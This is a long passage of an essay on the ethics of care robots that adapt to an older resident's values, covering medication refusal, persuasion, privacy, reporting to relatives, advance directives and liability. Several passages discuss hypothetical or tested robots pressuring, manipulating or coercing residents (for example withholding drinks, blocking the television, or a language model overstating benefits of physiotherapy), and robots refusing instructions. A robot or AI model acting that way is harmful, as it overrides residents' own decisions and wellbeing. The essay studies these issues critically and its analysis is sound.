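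A limit of three requests is reasonable, but the robot should ask again only if something has changed, for example if Ruth has eaten or if it can offer her the tablets with yoghurt. If it offers the yoghurt, it should tell her what is in it.

### When persuasion becomes pressure

Persuasion gives Ruth reasons she can judge for herself and leaves her free to say no. Manipulation bypasses her judgement, for example by deceiving her or playing on her fears. Coercion attaches a penalty to refusing.

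People can also deceive someone out of kindness. In another ACCOMPANY scenario, a woman wants her isolated father, Frank, to join an online fishing forum. One participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that he would see the forum as if by chance. This might well have cheered him up, but it would still have deceived him. The groups were more worried about coercion by the robot. They feared that Marie would become dehydrated if it tried to make her walk to the kitchen by refusing to fetch her a drink, and they disliked the idea of it blocking her view of the television until she raised her leg.

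Draper and Sorell add that cheerful offers to "do it together" can treat an adult like a child. If Ruth refuses to go for a walk, offering to go with her addresses her reason if she is afraid of tripping, but ignores it if she dislikes walking in the rain.

*Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model persuades people when it isn't told which tactics to use. ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, played a robot trying to get an older patient to physiotherapy. The fictional patient gave the same replies in all 14 conversations: she wasn't in the mood, she still wasn't up for it, her knee hurt, and finally she felt as if she had flu. The model always stopped pressing once she mentioned flu, but in 11 conversations it responded to the knee pain by suggesting an adapted session. It sometimes added that physiotherapy could help with the pain, although it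 didn't know what was wrong with her knee. In four conversations it pressed too little, offering alternatives before it had made the three attempts that physiotherapists and carers recommend.

In a second study, 27 Swiss adults with an average age of 36 rated five of the conversations. They found the model more persuasive when it had access to the patient's age and former job. The participants were only imagining being the patient, so this is weak evidence about how real patients would behave. Still, the finding matters for a value-sensing robot, which would have access to far more information about Ruth.

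People may also not notice when a robot has influenced them. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), one participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions, then said it was not persuasive at all. That is only one person, but it suggests a care home can't rely on asking Ruth whether she feels pushed.

The nurse among the experts in Poulsen and Burmeister (2017) objected to the robot using persuasion, perhaps for reasons like these. Banning all persuasion seems too strict, because it would also stop the robot from telling Ruth what her tablets are for. A better rule would let the robot use her values to decide what to offer and when, but not to find an argument she can't resist. If she loves company, for example, it could bring the tablets when her favourite carer is free to sit with her.

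### Cake

Ruth's right to refuse treatment doesn't oblige anyone to bring her cake. But if she can't easily reach the kitchen herself, a robot that won't fetch it is in effect restricting her diet.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot should give reasons whenever it refuses an instruction, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals. A person may insist when the instruction endangers only herself, but not when it endangers others, because they haven't accepted the risk. By this standard, the robot could tell Ruth once that cake will raise her blood sugar, offer a smaller slice, and then bring what she asks for. But it shouldn't take a slice to a neighbour who has trouble swallowing just because Ruth tells it to.

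This seems right for an ordinary slice of cake, but Slavkovik and colleagues also want people who overrule a robot to accept liability for the result. That may be reasonable for a surgeon who overrules a surgical robot, but it would be unreasonable to make a resident with memory loss accept liability for eating cake.

The robot also needs to know why the diet forbids cake. Most people with diabetes can eat some, so the ban may be a cautious line in a care plan that nobody discussed with Ruth. Her request may also be a warning sign, since hunger can be a symptom of low blood sugar. In that case she needs sugar quickly, and delaying it to discuss her diet would be dangerous. But if the diet forbids cake because Ruth has trouble swallowing, she could choke on it within minutes. The robot should then call a nurse before bringing any, so that Ruth can decide with someone who understands the danger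 and can help if she chokes.

### Fall detection in the bathroom

When Ruth turns off fall detection, she may be objecting only to the camera and still want help if she falls. The robot should treat her consent to the camera and her wish for help as separate questions.

Ruth should have real control over the robot's camera. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) counts the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as part of privacy, and recommends settings that people can see and reverse. In *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025), a study of wearable robots, participants insisted that the user must keep ultimate control. One 69-year-old man wanted the robot to stop immediately when told to, and only then ask whether he would like to change something or finish altogether. The order matters because if Ruth's robot argued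 before switching off its camera, it would be watching her undress during the discussion.

With the camera off, the robot could wait outside and call to her after an agreed time. If it calls after 15 minutes and fetches a nurse if she doesn't answer within two minutes, she can't lie on the floor unnoticed for much more than 17 minutes. She can ask for more time only by answering, so the wait won't be extended if she is unconscious. This protects her less well than a camera, because 17 minutes is a long time after a serious injury, but far better than a sensor that stays off all night because she forgot to turn it back on.

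Draper and Sorell also suggest letting people interrupt monitoring for short, clearly defined periods. They recognise that a carer could make someone turn the robot off before mistreating her, but reply that she might be no worse off than without a robot. This is true but not very reassuring, since relatives who know there is a robot may check on her less carefully. A supervisor could at least check whether the pauses tend to coincide with one carer's shifts.

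### "Don't tell my daughter"

Suppose Ruth slips, gets up again and asks the robot not to tell her daughter. The robot can respect her request and still tell a nurse, who can check her for injuries and find out why she fell. Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups similarly mostly accepted that health professionals could use the robot's information for treatment, but were uneasy about passing it to relatives. One participant would have told the family only about falls that the person couldn't get up from.

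Telling the nurse also needs some justification. One resident in the Swiss study said that trusting the robot meant being sure it wouldn't repeat what she told it, but the caregivers wanted an exception for information about residents' physical and psychological condition. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot ask for the resident's consent before telling staff that she is unwell. This is a good default if Ruth is tired or a little low. If she has hit her head, the robot should tell a nurse even if she objects, and tell her it is doing so.

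Ruth's daughter may ask the robot whether there have been any falls. It shouldn't lie to her. But if it says "no" when Ruth hasn't fallen and "I can't discuss that" when she has, her daughter will be able to infer a fall from the refusal. The robot should therefore give the same reply every time, such as suggesting that she ask her mother.

A robot that reported everything could make a person uncomfortable around it, though many people would prefer this simpler design. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) uses a fictional example to argue against a European proposal to scan private messages for illegal material. A lonely man's companion robot begins to send relatives and health workers regular reports on his conversations and emotional states. It still helps him around the house, but he no longer feels comfortable with it there.

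The story is fictional, but older people have similar fears. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards about AI helpers to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each an older person with memory problems and a family carer. A 71-year-old woman with memory problems worried that her children would ask the helper about her driving and that it would "rat you out". Others welcomed some reporting. A 69-year-old man said his children would need to know if he often made mistakes with money. The carers wanted to stay informed but feared a constant stream of alerts.

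A robot that reports every refusal may also detect fewer of them. If Ruth knows that her daughter will be told each time she refuses, she can accept the tablets, wait until the robot has gone and drop them into a plant pot. Staff records would then wrongly show that she had taken them.

Carers also have practical reasons to want fewer alerts. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), six caregivers wanted the robot to notify them directly and promptly when someone needed to step in. But seven participants suggested that continued use of such a system depends strongly on how much the caregiver will tolerate. The robot could alert staff to danger at once, hold less serious matters until their next round, and not report the rest.

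### When the family or the home disagrees

In a fourth ACCOMPANY scenario, Louis, 75, plays poker online through his robot and won't let it report his falls. After one fall he lay on the floor so long that he developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him. His carers want to reprogram the robot to report his falls and stop the poker.

Some participants thought the gambling was Louis's own business. Two professional carers suspected that the family might be protecting their inheritance. Surprisingly, older participants were more sympathetic to the family. They pointed out that if Louis lost his house, his children would have to deal with the consequences.

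Jenkins and Draper conclude, as Draper and Sorell do, that carers may sometimes limit a person's autonomy now to protect it later. This is a good argument for fall alerts, but as a general principle it would justify too many restrictions, since almost any unhealthy pleasure might shorten someone's independence. A care home that relies on this argument should have to say which ability the resident is likely to lose, and how soon.

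The robot also has to distinguish what relatives know from what they want. If Ruth's daughter says that her mother has always hated fuss, that is evidence about Ruth's values. If the daughter says that she herself would sleep better with the camera on, that is her own interest. The robot should consider it, but not add it to Ruth's value priority list. Otherwise the robot could override Ruth in the name of Ruth's values while following her daughter's.

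Care providers have interests too. One professional carer would have told Louis that they could no longer support him at home unless he accepted alerts. That is fair if they can't keep him safe without alerts, but a threat if they only want to save time. In the Swiss study, caregivers wanted to stop some residents from walking back from therapy alone, partly because looking for lost residents takes staff away from others. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept her decision and then tell staff, who can step in if necessary. This rightly puts the burden on the home rather than on Ruth, because the home decides how many staff it has.

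In Chang and colleagues' study, some people with memory problems hoped an AI helper would speak up for them when they no longer could. Most participants thought families would find it hard to accuse a machine of selfish motives. But the carers wanted control over the helper. This is a serious obstacle, because a robot that belongs to the care home and takes instructions from the family cannot easily oppose either on the person's behalf.

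### Earlier wishes and present ones

Ruth may also disagree with her earlier self. The best-known argument about this concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He asks whether her doctors should now let her die of a treatable illness, even though she is enjoying her life.

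Dworkin thought they should follow the document. He based this on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in things we enjoy while we do them. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives the example of a casual game of golf, where someone who doesn't care for golf isn't making a mistake. Critical interests are in what makes a life good as a whole, and a person whose critical interests go unmet is worse off even if she doesn't notice. Dworkin held that Margo could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier view still had authority. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he accepted that following the document might look cruel, but thought ignoring it would be crueller because doing so would violate her autonomy and dignity.

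The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard such a document when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Healthy people who sign one know little about what dementia will be like for them, and can't revise it later based on experience. Many people also have no grand plan for their lives that dementia could spoil. The Hastings Center's essay *Avoiding Dementia, Causing Moral Distress*, which replies to her, accepts her point that many people with dementia adjust well and don't suffer. In *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that society has a duty to protect the interests of people living with disabilities, including dementia.

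Dworkin's strongest point is that we care about more than how our lives feel. Most of us wouldn't want to be kept cheerful by people who ignored everything we had stood for. But his argument assumes that people with dementia can no longer have critical interests. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes this in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, arguing that many of them can still value things, not merely want them. If so, we have the same kind of reason to respect some of Margo's present wishes as we have to respect her earlier ones.

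No care robot should decide whether Margo lives, but a robot serving lunch would face a smaller version of the problem if Ruth, the long-standing vegetarian, reached for a pork sausage. Dworkin's argument would favour stopping her, while Dresser's would favour letting her enjoy it. Following Jaworska, someone could ask Ruth whether she still minds about eating animals. The robot could also offer her a vegetarian sausage, which might satisfy everyone. If she refused it and took the pork, the robot shouldn't take her plate away, because that would upset her to uphold a principle she may no longer hold.

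On Dworkin's argument, a robot's own records also have little authority. Margo signed a document about a particular choice, knowing what it was for. A value priority list that a robot has inferred from Ruth's behaviour is only a guess, and it doesn't become her considered wish just because she can no longer correct it. A 70-year-old woman in Chang and colleagues' study suggested including the helper in a person's legal paperwork while she still had her faculties. Ruth could do something similar now by correcting the list with a nurse and saying which parts should still count if she later seems to want something else.

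### Back to the tablets

When Ruth refuses her tablets, the robot's response should depend mainly on how much harm a missed dose could do and whether anyone has good reason to doubt that she can make this decision. The robot shouldn't judge either of these itself. A nurse or pharmacist can mark each medicine in advance with the risk of missing it, including how many doses she can safely miss. Because the law presumes that Ruth can decide, her diagnosis alone isn't enough to put her in the right-hand column. Staff should list more specific reasons for doubt, such as her not knowing what the tablets are for after a clear explanation.

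| | Ruth can clearly decide | There is real doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low harm** | Ask why, offer the tablets once more if something changes, then accept and record it | Explain more simply, try again at a better time, then accept and tell the nurse on the next round |
| **High harm** | Explain the danger, tell her that it is calling a nurse, and call one; her refusal stands | Call a nurse at once and stay nearby; the nurse assesses her and decides what to do |

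When the harm is low and Ruth is clearly able to decide, pressing her further would harm her more than missing a tablet. The robot still records the refusal, because another nurse might otherwise assume that she had taken the dose. It doesn't tell her daughter, and in this it differs from the robot that Kim and colleagues built.

If it is unclear whether she understands the decision but refusing would do little harm, there is time to help her. She may understand better after a rest or with a familiar carer. The nurse needs to know about the refusal because it could be an early sign of an infection or worsening memory, even if missing the tablet hardly matters.

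When the potential harm is serious and Ruth is clearly able to decide, the nurse comes to make sure she has the facts and to look for an alternative, such as a different medicine. The nurse cannot overrule her. The visit may still feel like pressure, so the robot should tell Ruth she can still say no.

If the harm could be serious and there is doubt, waiting could be dangerous, but so could letting the robot decide. The robot is still banned from using force or trickery while it waits for the nurse. If Ruth tells it to leave, it can wait outside the door.

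Ruth can also move from one row to the other without changing her mind, because one missed dose may do no harm but seven consecutive missed doses could. A robot that treated each evening separately would accept every refusal, and nobody would notice the pattern until she was ill.

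## Should a robot make these judgements at all?

Even if a nurse handles the hard decisions about Ruth's tablets, the robot settles smaller ones by itself, such as whether to knock and whether to ask again. Some people think a machine shouldn't make even these decisions. Only one known study has put the original proposal directly to experts and possible users, and Poulsen and Burmeister ran it themselves.

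### The 2017 study

In June and July 2017, a registered nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist reviewed a design for a robot that delivers medicine in a nursing home. They read three scenarios, each in three versions, with the patient putting a different value first in each version. They judged each of the robot's decisions, then said what an older person they knew would think of it.

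Three of the four agreed that the robot was sensitive to values and would give good, individual care, but the group disagreed on whether it was acceptable. Three also doubted how sensitive human carers are. The computer scientist said that a human carer can be "devious or malcontent". The computer ethicist thought that AI was "definitely not up to scratch" for the job. All four objected to the robot providing comfort. The nurse wanted it to assist carers, not replace them, with staff checking its work until they trusted it.

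The strongest objection was to the robot's use of persuasion. In the original design, the robot could bring the medicine to a reluctant patient's mouth. The nurse said this would be unacceptable in any carer, and that robots would have to meet Australian professional standards, which meant "no threats, intimidation, misdirection or lying". The robotics academic warned that a patient might already have taken the tablets without the robot detecting it, so pressing the patient to take them could cause a double dose. The computer ethicist suggested that the robot could stand in front of the television instead, but Poulsen and Burmeister thought this might also be intimidating. They removed direct persuasion before the next stage. That was the right decision, but the public therefore judged a gentler robot than the experts had.

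In August and September, 102 people from around the world took an online survey, and 50 of them completed it. They imagined being the older person in two scenarios, the second of which was the closed door. The 50 answered as follows (one answer is missing from the last row):

| Scenario and top value | Felt the robot respected how they want to be treated (yes / no / undecided) | Would trust its decision (yes / no / undecided) |
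|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomy | 45 / 2 / 3 | 40 / 4 / 6 |
| 1: Respect | 40 / 5 / 5 | 30 / 13 / 7 |
| 1: Dignity | 20 / 25 / 5 | 35 / 11 / 4 |
| 2: Privacy | 45 / 3 / 2 | 48 / 2 / 0 |
| 2: Independence | 41 / 3 / 6 | 39 / 7 / 4 |
| 2: Social connectedness | 38 / 10 / 2 | 37 / 9 / 3 |

On average, 38 of the 50 said yes to each question. The exception was the robot that put dignity first. Only 20 people thought it had respected them, although 35 trusted its decision, so at least 15 trusted the decision without feeling respected. When the robot put respect first, at least 10 people felt respected but didn't say they would trust it. A care home that asked Ruth only whether she trusted her robot could easily miss that she disliked how it treated her. The published paper describes only the closed-door scenario in detail, so readers can't tell why so few people felt respected by the robot that put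 dignity first.

About two thirds of respondents (66%) said they were likely or very likely to use the robot. The same proportion would need to understand how it makes decisions before trusting it, while 20% would trust it without understanding this. Most (82%) wanted to be able to change how it decides.

These answers are encouraging about the idea but provide very little evidence about a real robot, which none of the respondents met. The scenarios specified what the patient valued, and the robot was always right about it, so the survey tested whether people approve of a robot acting on known values, not whether a robot can discover them. The survey also didn't include a robot that always knocks, which might have scored just as well with most people. Some respondents had to imagine priorities they didn't hold, which may be why approval at the closed door fell from 45 to 38 when the imagined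 patient wanted company and the robot walked in. Half the people who started didn't finish, and those who disliked the whole idea may have been more likely to drop out.

Only 12 of the 50 participants were aged 50 to 79. Ten of the 12 were likely or very likely to use the robot, and four (33%) would trust it without understanding it, compared with 13% of younger participants. Poulsen and Burmeister took this as a good sign, but also worried that some older people may be so desperate for care that they would accept a technology before seeing it. Four people are too few to support either interpretation.

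### What carers are defending

People were more sceptical when they considered a whole care home instead of single decisions. Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings*, describe a workshop with four older members of the public and four professionals who had done research in care homes. Both groups tried sensors and saw several robots, including the humanoid Pepper and the four-legged Spot. They then discussed a dining room where robots would help take orders and carry food.

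The professionals opposed automating any of the social side of care. They pointed out that a meal is when a carer gets to know someone and checks how they are. The carer may also have to decide then whether to put the person's health or freedom first, which is the kind of judgement that a value-sensing robot would take over. They preferred robots to work "backstage", carrying bedsheets and equipment. The public group was less critical, and some of its members liked the idea of a robot pet. But the group noted that a person who clears away your plate will ask if you want more.

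Eight people are too few to represent care homes in general, and the professionals had a stake in the answer because they feared that automation would devalue carers' skills. They also know far more than most survey respondents about what happens at a meal.

*From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) describes those skills more fully. Researchers in Austria talked to seven care workers and three care-home residents about what good care means. The study describes how trust builds slowly through routine. A care worker might begin by washing someone's back and take on more intimate care as the person gets used to her. One client was so ashamed of a wound that she let only one care worker dress it. Staff also negotiate all day, for example by encouraging someone who doesn't want to eat to try a spoonful or two.

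In the same study, staff had to guess what residents wanted once the residents could no longer tell them. One care worker said that they do "what we suspect is best, but maybe that is not right". Relatives could help, but some had out-of-date information or confused their own wishes with the resident's. In the researchers' fictional scene, a woman's children disagree about her usual bedtime and the robot reports the average. If one child says eight o'clock and another says eleven, half past nine may be wrong whichever of them is right. A care worker who heard both answers would at least realise that she didn't know the woman's usual bedtime.

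### Does the carer have to understand?

According to care ethics, carers can work out what good care requires only while they are giving it. That seems to require understanding the person being cared for, and few people would say that a robot understands Ruth as a nurse does. So perhaps a robot can't give good care. Poulsen and Burmeister accepted most of this argument in 2019, but tried to avoid its conclusion by giving the robot "computational consciousness".

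They planned to use LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), a software model that Bernard Baars and Stan Franklin based on Baars's global workspace theory. In this theory, many specialised processes in the mind run at the same time and compete for attention. The winner broadcasts its information to all the others, which makes that information conscious. Ruth's robot might prioritise the fact that she hasn't answered over its battery level, and broadcast that fact to the parts of its software that handle memory, planning and speech.

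This is a sensible way to organise a robot's attention, but it doesn't provide the understanding that the argument requires. Broadcasting the fact that Ruth's door is closed won't tell the robot that she hates people seeing her in her nightdress. Consciousness also wouldn't reliably prevent the disaster Poulsen and Burmeister feared, in which a robot keeps patients in bed so that they can't fall. Human carers are conscious, yet some have tied patients down for the same reason, and it took better rules and training to stop them.

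Poulsen and Burmeister also hoped patients might feel better cared for because a conscious robot "cares". But they had said the robot doesn't need experiences, so a patient who felt this way could be badly mistaken about what was looking after her.

The appeal to consciousness also conflicts with the survey. Poulsen and Burmeister concluded that patients probably couldn't examine or change the way a conscious robot makes ethical decisions, which is what most respondents wanted to do. Ruth could still correct her list of values, but if the robot ignored the list one evening, she might never find out why.

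Fortunately, the proposal doesn't need consciousness. Tolmeijer (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, sets out a widely used scale by the philosopher James Moor, with four kinds of ethical agent:

- **Ethical-impact agents** affect people for better or worse, as a medicine trolley does if it runs over Ruth's foot.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have no ethics explicitly in their software, but their design makes them behave well. A trolley that stops when it detects a foot is one.
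- **Explicit ethical agents** use ethical knowledge or reasoning to decide what to do. A robot that weighs Ruth's privacy against her wish for company belongs here.
- **Full ethical agents** can also make and justify ethical judgements in general. Only humans currently qualify, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentions.

A value-sensing robot only has to be an explicit ethical agent. Poulsen defended it on that basis in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a joint paper in which he, Byford and colleagues each reply to critics of moral machines. His replies don't appeal to consciousness. Language models have since become fairly good at working out what people mean by a vague goal, without anyone first establishing that the models were conscious.

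Part of the original argument still holds. A nurse can notice something important that nobody told her to look for, and a robot is more likely to miss it. Ruth may also want someone to understand her, even if that doesn't change what they do. The client with the wound probably wasn't looking for the most accurate bandaging. These are good reasons to limit which jobs a robot takes over, but they don't show that it would be wrong for a robot to choose between knocking and going in.

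### Safe robots or moral robots?

Other critics object to robots making moral decisions at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine six reasons for building artificial moral agents and reject them all. They use the term for robots that reason about moral questions, beyond safety, without a human's input at the time. Van Wynsberghe developed the design method that Poulsen and Burmeister adapted, so this critique doesn't come from people who oppose care robots.

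They first distinguish working in a place where moral questions arise from having to answer those questions. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, but people train and supervise it rather than expect it to reason about ethics. Similarly, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

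Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers already know how. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They call machines with such protections "safe robots", and argue that calling them moral invites people to believe that the machines care. It is also often unclear what a moral robot should do. If an older person asks for a fourth glass of wine, a robot that fetches it may harm her health, and one that refuses restricts her freedom. Finally, people who leave moral decisions to machines may get worse at making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore call for a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills.

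The best reply is that a safe robot can still treat someone badly. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan point out that a robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take her medicine even if she had refused it. Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, imagines a very weak patient with sound judgement who decides to stop eating, but whose robot carer keeps feeding her without injuring her. Christian Rossiter's case in Perth was much like this, but his carers were human and took the question to a court.

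This shows that robots need to respect more than safety, but it doesn't yet show that they need moral reasoning to do so, because designers can program a robot to stop when someone refuses. Alejandro Rosas, another co-author, thinks that the healthcare robots of the time needed only rules of this kind, which connect facts to actions and leave the moral reasoning to the programmers. Much of what Ruth's robot does could work this way. If a nurse has recorded that Ruth likes people to knock, the robot can knock without weighing anything.

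Formosa and Ryan argue that a robot has to weigh conflicting values itself when handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is a self-driving car about to crash. Care homes seldom have such emergencies, and a robot there can usually wait a few minutes for a nurse. For the robot at Ruth's door, the better argument is that the decisions are too small and frequent for a nurse to approve each one.

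The glass of wine is harder for the defenders, because they disagree about it. Formosa and Ryan would usually have the robot fetch it, since we don't normally overrule other adults for the sake of their health. Erica Neely thinks it depends on what the robot is for. If it is only there to help with physical tasks, it should bring the wine. If the person has accepted it as a carer for her health, it should probably refuse, though perhaps not if she is dying and the wine would cheer her up. Anderson and Anderson would have the robot follow the doctor's instructions about when to report heavy drinking. Poulsen holds that fixed values such as wellbeing should always come before adjustable ones such as pleasure, which seems to mean that the robot should refuse a fourth glass.

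Poulsen's answer would be the worst for Ruth. If wellbeing always outranks pleasure, the robot could also refuse her cake or a late night, although she has every right to both. It would be better to fix specific protections in advance than a goal as broad as wellbeing. The critics asked how anyone would tell a good robot from a bad one, and this disagreement shows that they have a point, although nurses would disagree about the wine too. A care home can have Ruth and the staff settle such questions beforehand, so that the robot doesn't have to decide when she asks for wine.

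Elsewhere, Poulsen proposes a much narrower role for the robot, which he calls "limited moral freedom". It may make ethical decisions only within situations that people have defined in advance. An autonomous wheelchair could let an impatient user steer, which gives him more independence, but would take back control if he was about to hit someone. Poulsen would exclude surgical robots entirely, because an adjustment to suit the patient could disrupt the operation. With these limits, he and the critics disagree much more about terminology than about which robots to build.

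Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, doubts that anyone should use them in the real world. He and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. A similar weakness would be serious in a robot that stores what Ruth cares about most, because someone who altered its rules could use that knowledge against her. Winfield also wants every care robot to be able to explain in plain language why it has just done something. If it makes ethical decisions, it should also answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" Both abilities would help provide the understanding that two thirds of the survey respondents said they needed.

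Poulsen compares the worry about losing moral skills to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, which he says has never proved true. He adds that people will always need moral reasoning to deal with one another. But care workers could lose a more specific skill. The Austrian care workers learned to read residents' faces by spending time with them, and a nurse who no longer brings Ruth her tablets will get less of that practice. The robot's idea of Ruth's values would also become less reliable, because the robot is supposed to check it with her carers, who would gradually know less about her. Formosa and Ryan, who defend moral machines in general, advise particular caution with care robots for this reason.

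### What is the visit for?

A more practical approach is to ask what each piece of care is for. *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, by van Wynsberghe and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, calls this the nature-of-activities approach. It distinguishes goal-directed activities, such as surgery, which are worth doing mainly for their results, from practice-oriented activities, such as spending an evening with friends, which are worth doing mainly for their own sake. A robot that achieves the same surgical result more safely is an improvement, but sending a robot to see your friends in your place would defeat the purpose of the evening.

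Most care combines a practical task with human contact. A carer who lifts a patient out of bed and into her wheelchair also makes eye contact, sees how the patient is doing and earns some of the trust that later care will depend on. Some people see being lifted as only transport and would rather have a machine do it, while others value the human contact. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* treats both views as legitimate and would generally let the older person choose, though a nursing home can't grant every request.

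Designers can sometimes split a care task between a robot and a nurse. Nurses who collect urine from children having chemotherapy risk exposure to toxic drugs. Van Wynsberghe's proposed "wee-bot" would collect the sample from the toilet only after a nurse had confirmed that she was there, then bring it to her. The robot would take over the dangerous part, and the nurse would keep her contact with the child and her responsibility for the test.

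In Ruth's case, a robot could carry the tablets along the corridor and a nurse could hand them over. This would save less time than sending the robot alone, but would keep most of what the visit is for. The nurse may notice, for example, that Ruth is more muddled than yesterday. That is useful, but it isn't in the job description and depends on the nurse having come to do something else. A home that listed only the visit's official purpose would therefore wrongly class it as a delivery.

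The approach also exposes a gap in the value priority list. If Ruth puts company first, the robot treats this as a reason to go in and see her. But she may mean human company, in which case the robot would best act on her values by staying away and letting a nurse bring the tablets. A value-sensing robot should be able to reach that conclusion, even though its manufacturer would have little reason to encourage it.

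### Compared with what?

A fair comparison would set the robot against rushed nurses as well as an ideal nurse with half an hour to spare. One resident in *From care practices to speculative vignettes* could always tell when staff were under pressure, "because then they're quick". A robot could wait while Ruth found her glasses. But a rushed nurse can slow down when she sees that something is wrong, without needing to be programmed to do so. Some residents might reasonably prefer the robot for their tablets on an ordinary evening, but even a rushed nurse may be safer for anything that depends on noticing a change.

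Another alternative is a robot that treats everyone alike. Formosa and Ryan argue that such a "dumb bot" can't be morally better than one that considers the circumstances, because it can't take any of them into account. That is true if the adaptive robot usually judges the circumstances correctly. A robot that always knocks will annoy a sociable resident every evening, but she will know what to expect. An adaptive robot that has misread her may make mistakes that neither she nor the staff can predict.

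The strongest alternative to a robot that infers residents' values is one with settings that residents choose for themselves. Suppose that 70 out of 100 residents want the robot to knock and 30 want it to come straight in. A robot that always knocks suits 70. If 80 residents choose a setting and the other 20 leave it on "knock", the robot suits all 80 who chose. If the other 20 have the same mix of preferences as the whole group, it also suits 14 of them, for a total of 94. A robot that ignored the settings and inferred what everyone wanted would have to be right about more than 94 residents to do better.

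It would make more sense to follow the settings and use inference only for the 20 residents who hadn't chosen. If the robot was right about 90% of them, it would suit 98 residents in all, so sensing their values would help four people in a hundred. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a robot that guesses is likely to add little for residents who can easily say what they want. Residents who can't could gain more, but their wishes were the hardest for the Austrian care workers to interpret, and they are the least able to correct a mistake.

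Settings have the same weakness as rankings, because Ruth may choose "come straight in" without thinking of the evenings when she is on the toilet. A robot could combine the two methods by following her setting, knocking when the situation is unusual, and suggesting a new setting if she keeps objecting. She or a nurse would then decide whether to accept it. This would give the 82% who wanted control most of what they asked for, and the robot would still learn.

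All these comparisons assume that the home keeps its staff. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* warns that once institutions have bought robots on a large scale, economic pressure may lead them to use the robots whatever their patients prefer. The professionals in Boudouraki and colleagues' workshop also distrusted management, and expected care homes to use any data about workers to cut costs. If Ruth's home stops employing an evening nurse because it has the robot, Ruth can no longer choose a person over the machine, and the robot has nobody to call when she doesn't answer her door.

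## Who is responsible when the robot decides badly?

Suppose Ruth falls at 7:50 in the evening and breaks her hip. At 8:00 the robot arrives with her tablets, knocks and gets no answer. It has learned that she values her privacy, so it waits outside. A nurse finds her at six the next morning.

People can also lie undiscovered when no robot is involved. In a 2020 study by Poulsen and colleagues, a 68-year-old man with a master key to the units in his village described finding a woman on her kitchen floor after nearly 12 hours. He wanted robots to be able to raise the alarm. Ruth's robot had the opposite effect, because a nurse bringing her tablets at eight would have found her.

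The robot didn't break her hip, so a claim would mostly concern the ten hours that followed. Lying on a hard floor for that long can cause pressure sores, dehydration and kidney damage. Who has to pay for this depends on what went wrong:

| Fault | How it could have happened | Who would probably answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | The robot took her silence for another request to be left alone | The manufacturer |
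| Wrong limit | The rule about calling a nurse applied only to residents who like people to come straight in | Whoever wrote the rule, usually the manufacturer |
| Sensor failure | A door sensor wrongly reported that she had gone out | The manufacturers of the robot and the sensor, or the home if it had ignored a fault warning |
| A carer's reliance on the robot | The robot called, but the nurse assumed it was another false alarm | The home, as her employer, and possibly the nurse |
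| Poor set-up | A manager had raised the waiting time from two minutes to all night | The home, and possibly the manufacturer |

A wrong inference is rarely the whole explanation. The robot may even have been right that Ruth values her privacy, but she would still want help with a broken hip. If a guess about her preferences could stop the robot from calling a nurse, the limit on what such guesses can override was also wrong.

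The nurse's share of the blame depends on what the home had told her. If the robot had raised 40 false alarms that month, her mistake is more understandable, and the home is more to blame for not fixing the problem. If the home had dropped its night round because it had a robot, the home is mainly at fault. The manufacturer may share the blame for the waiting time, because it could have expected tired staff to turn down a nuisance alarm and shouldn't have let them turn it down that far.

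### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Under the new rules, Ruth would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. She could claim against the robot's manufacturer, the maker of a defective component or, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer.

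The care home is usually not liable under the directive, so a claim against it would be for negligence under national law. But a home that substantially modifies a robot and puts it back into service can count as its manufacturer. Replacing the emergency rules with its own might make the home a manufacturer, but choosing from the settings provided wouldn't.

If the manufacturer and the home are both at fault, the manufacturer still has to compensate Ruth in full and then try to recover some of the money from the home. She could receive less if she was at fault herself, for example by carelessly turning off the fall alarm, although her memory loss would make carelessness hard to argue.

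A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users and, if the product is meant to prevent harm, whether it prevented that harm. A robot sold partly as a fall alarm would do badly on this test if it had stayed outside Ruth's door for ten hours.

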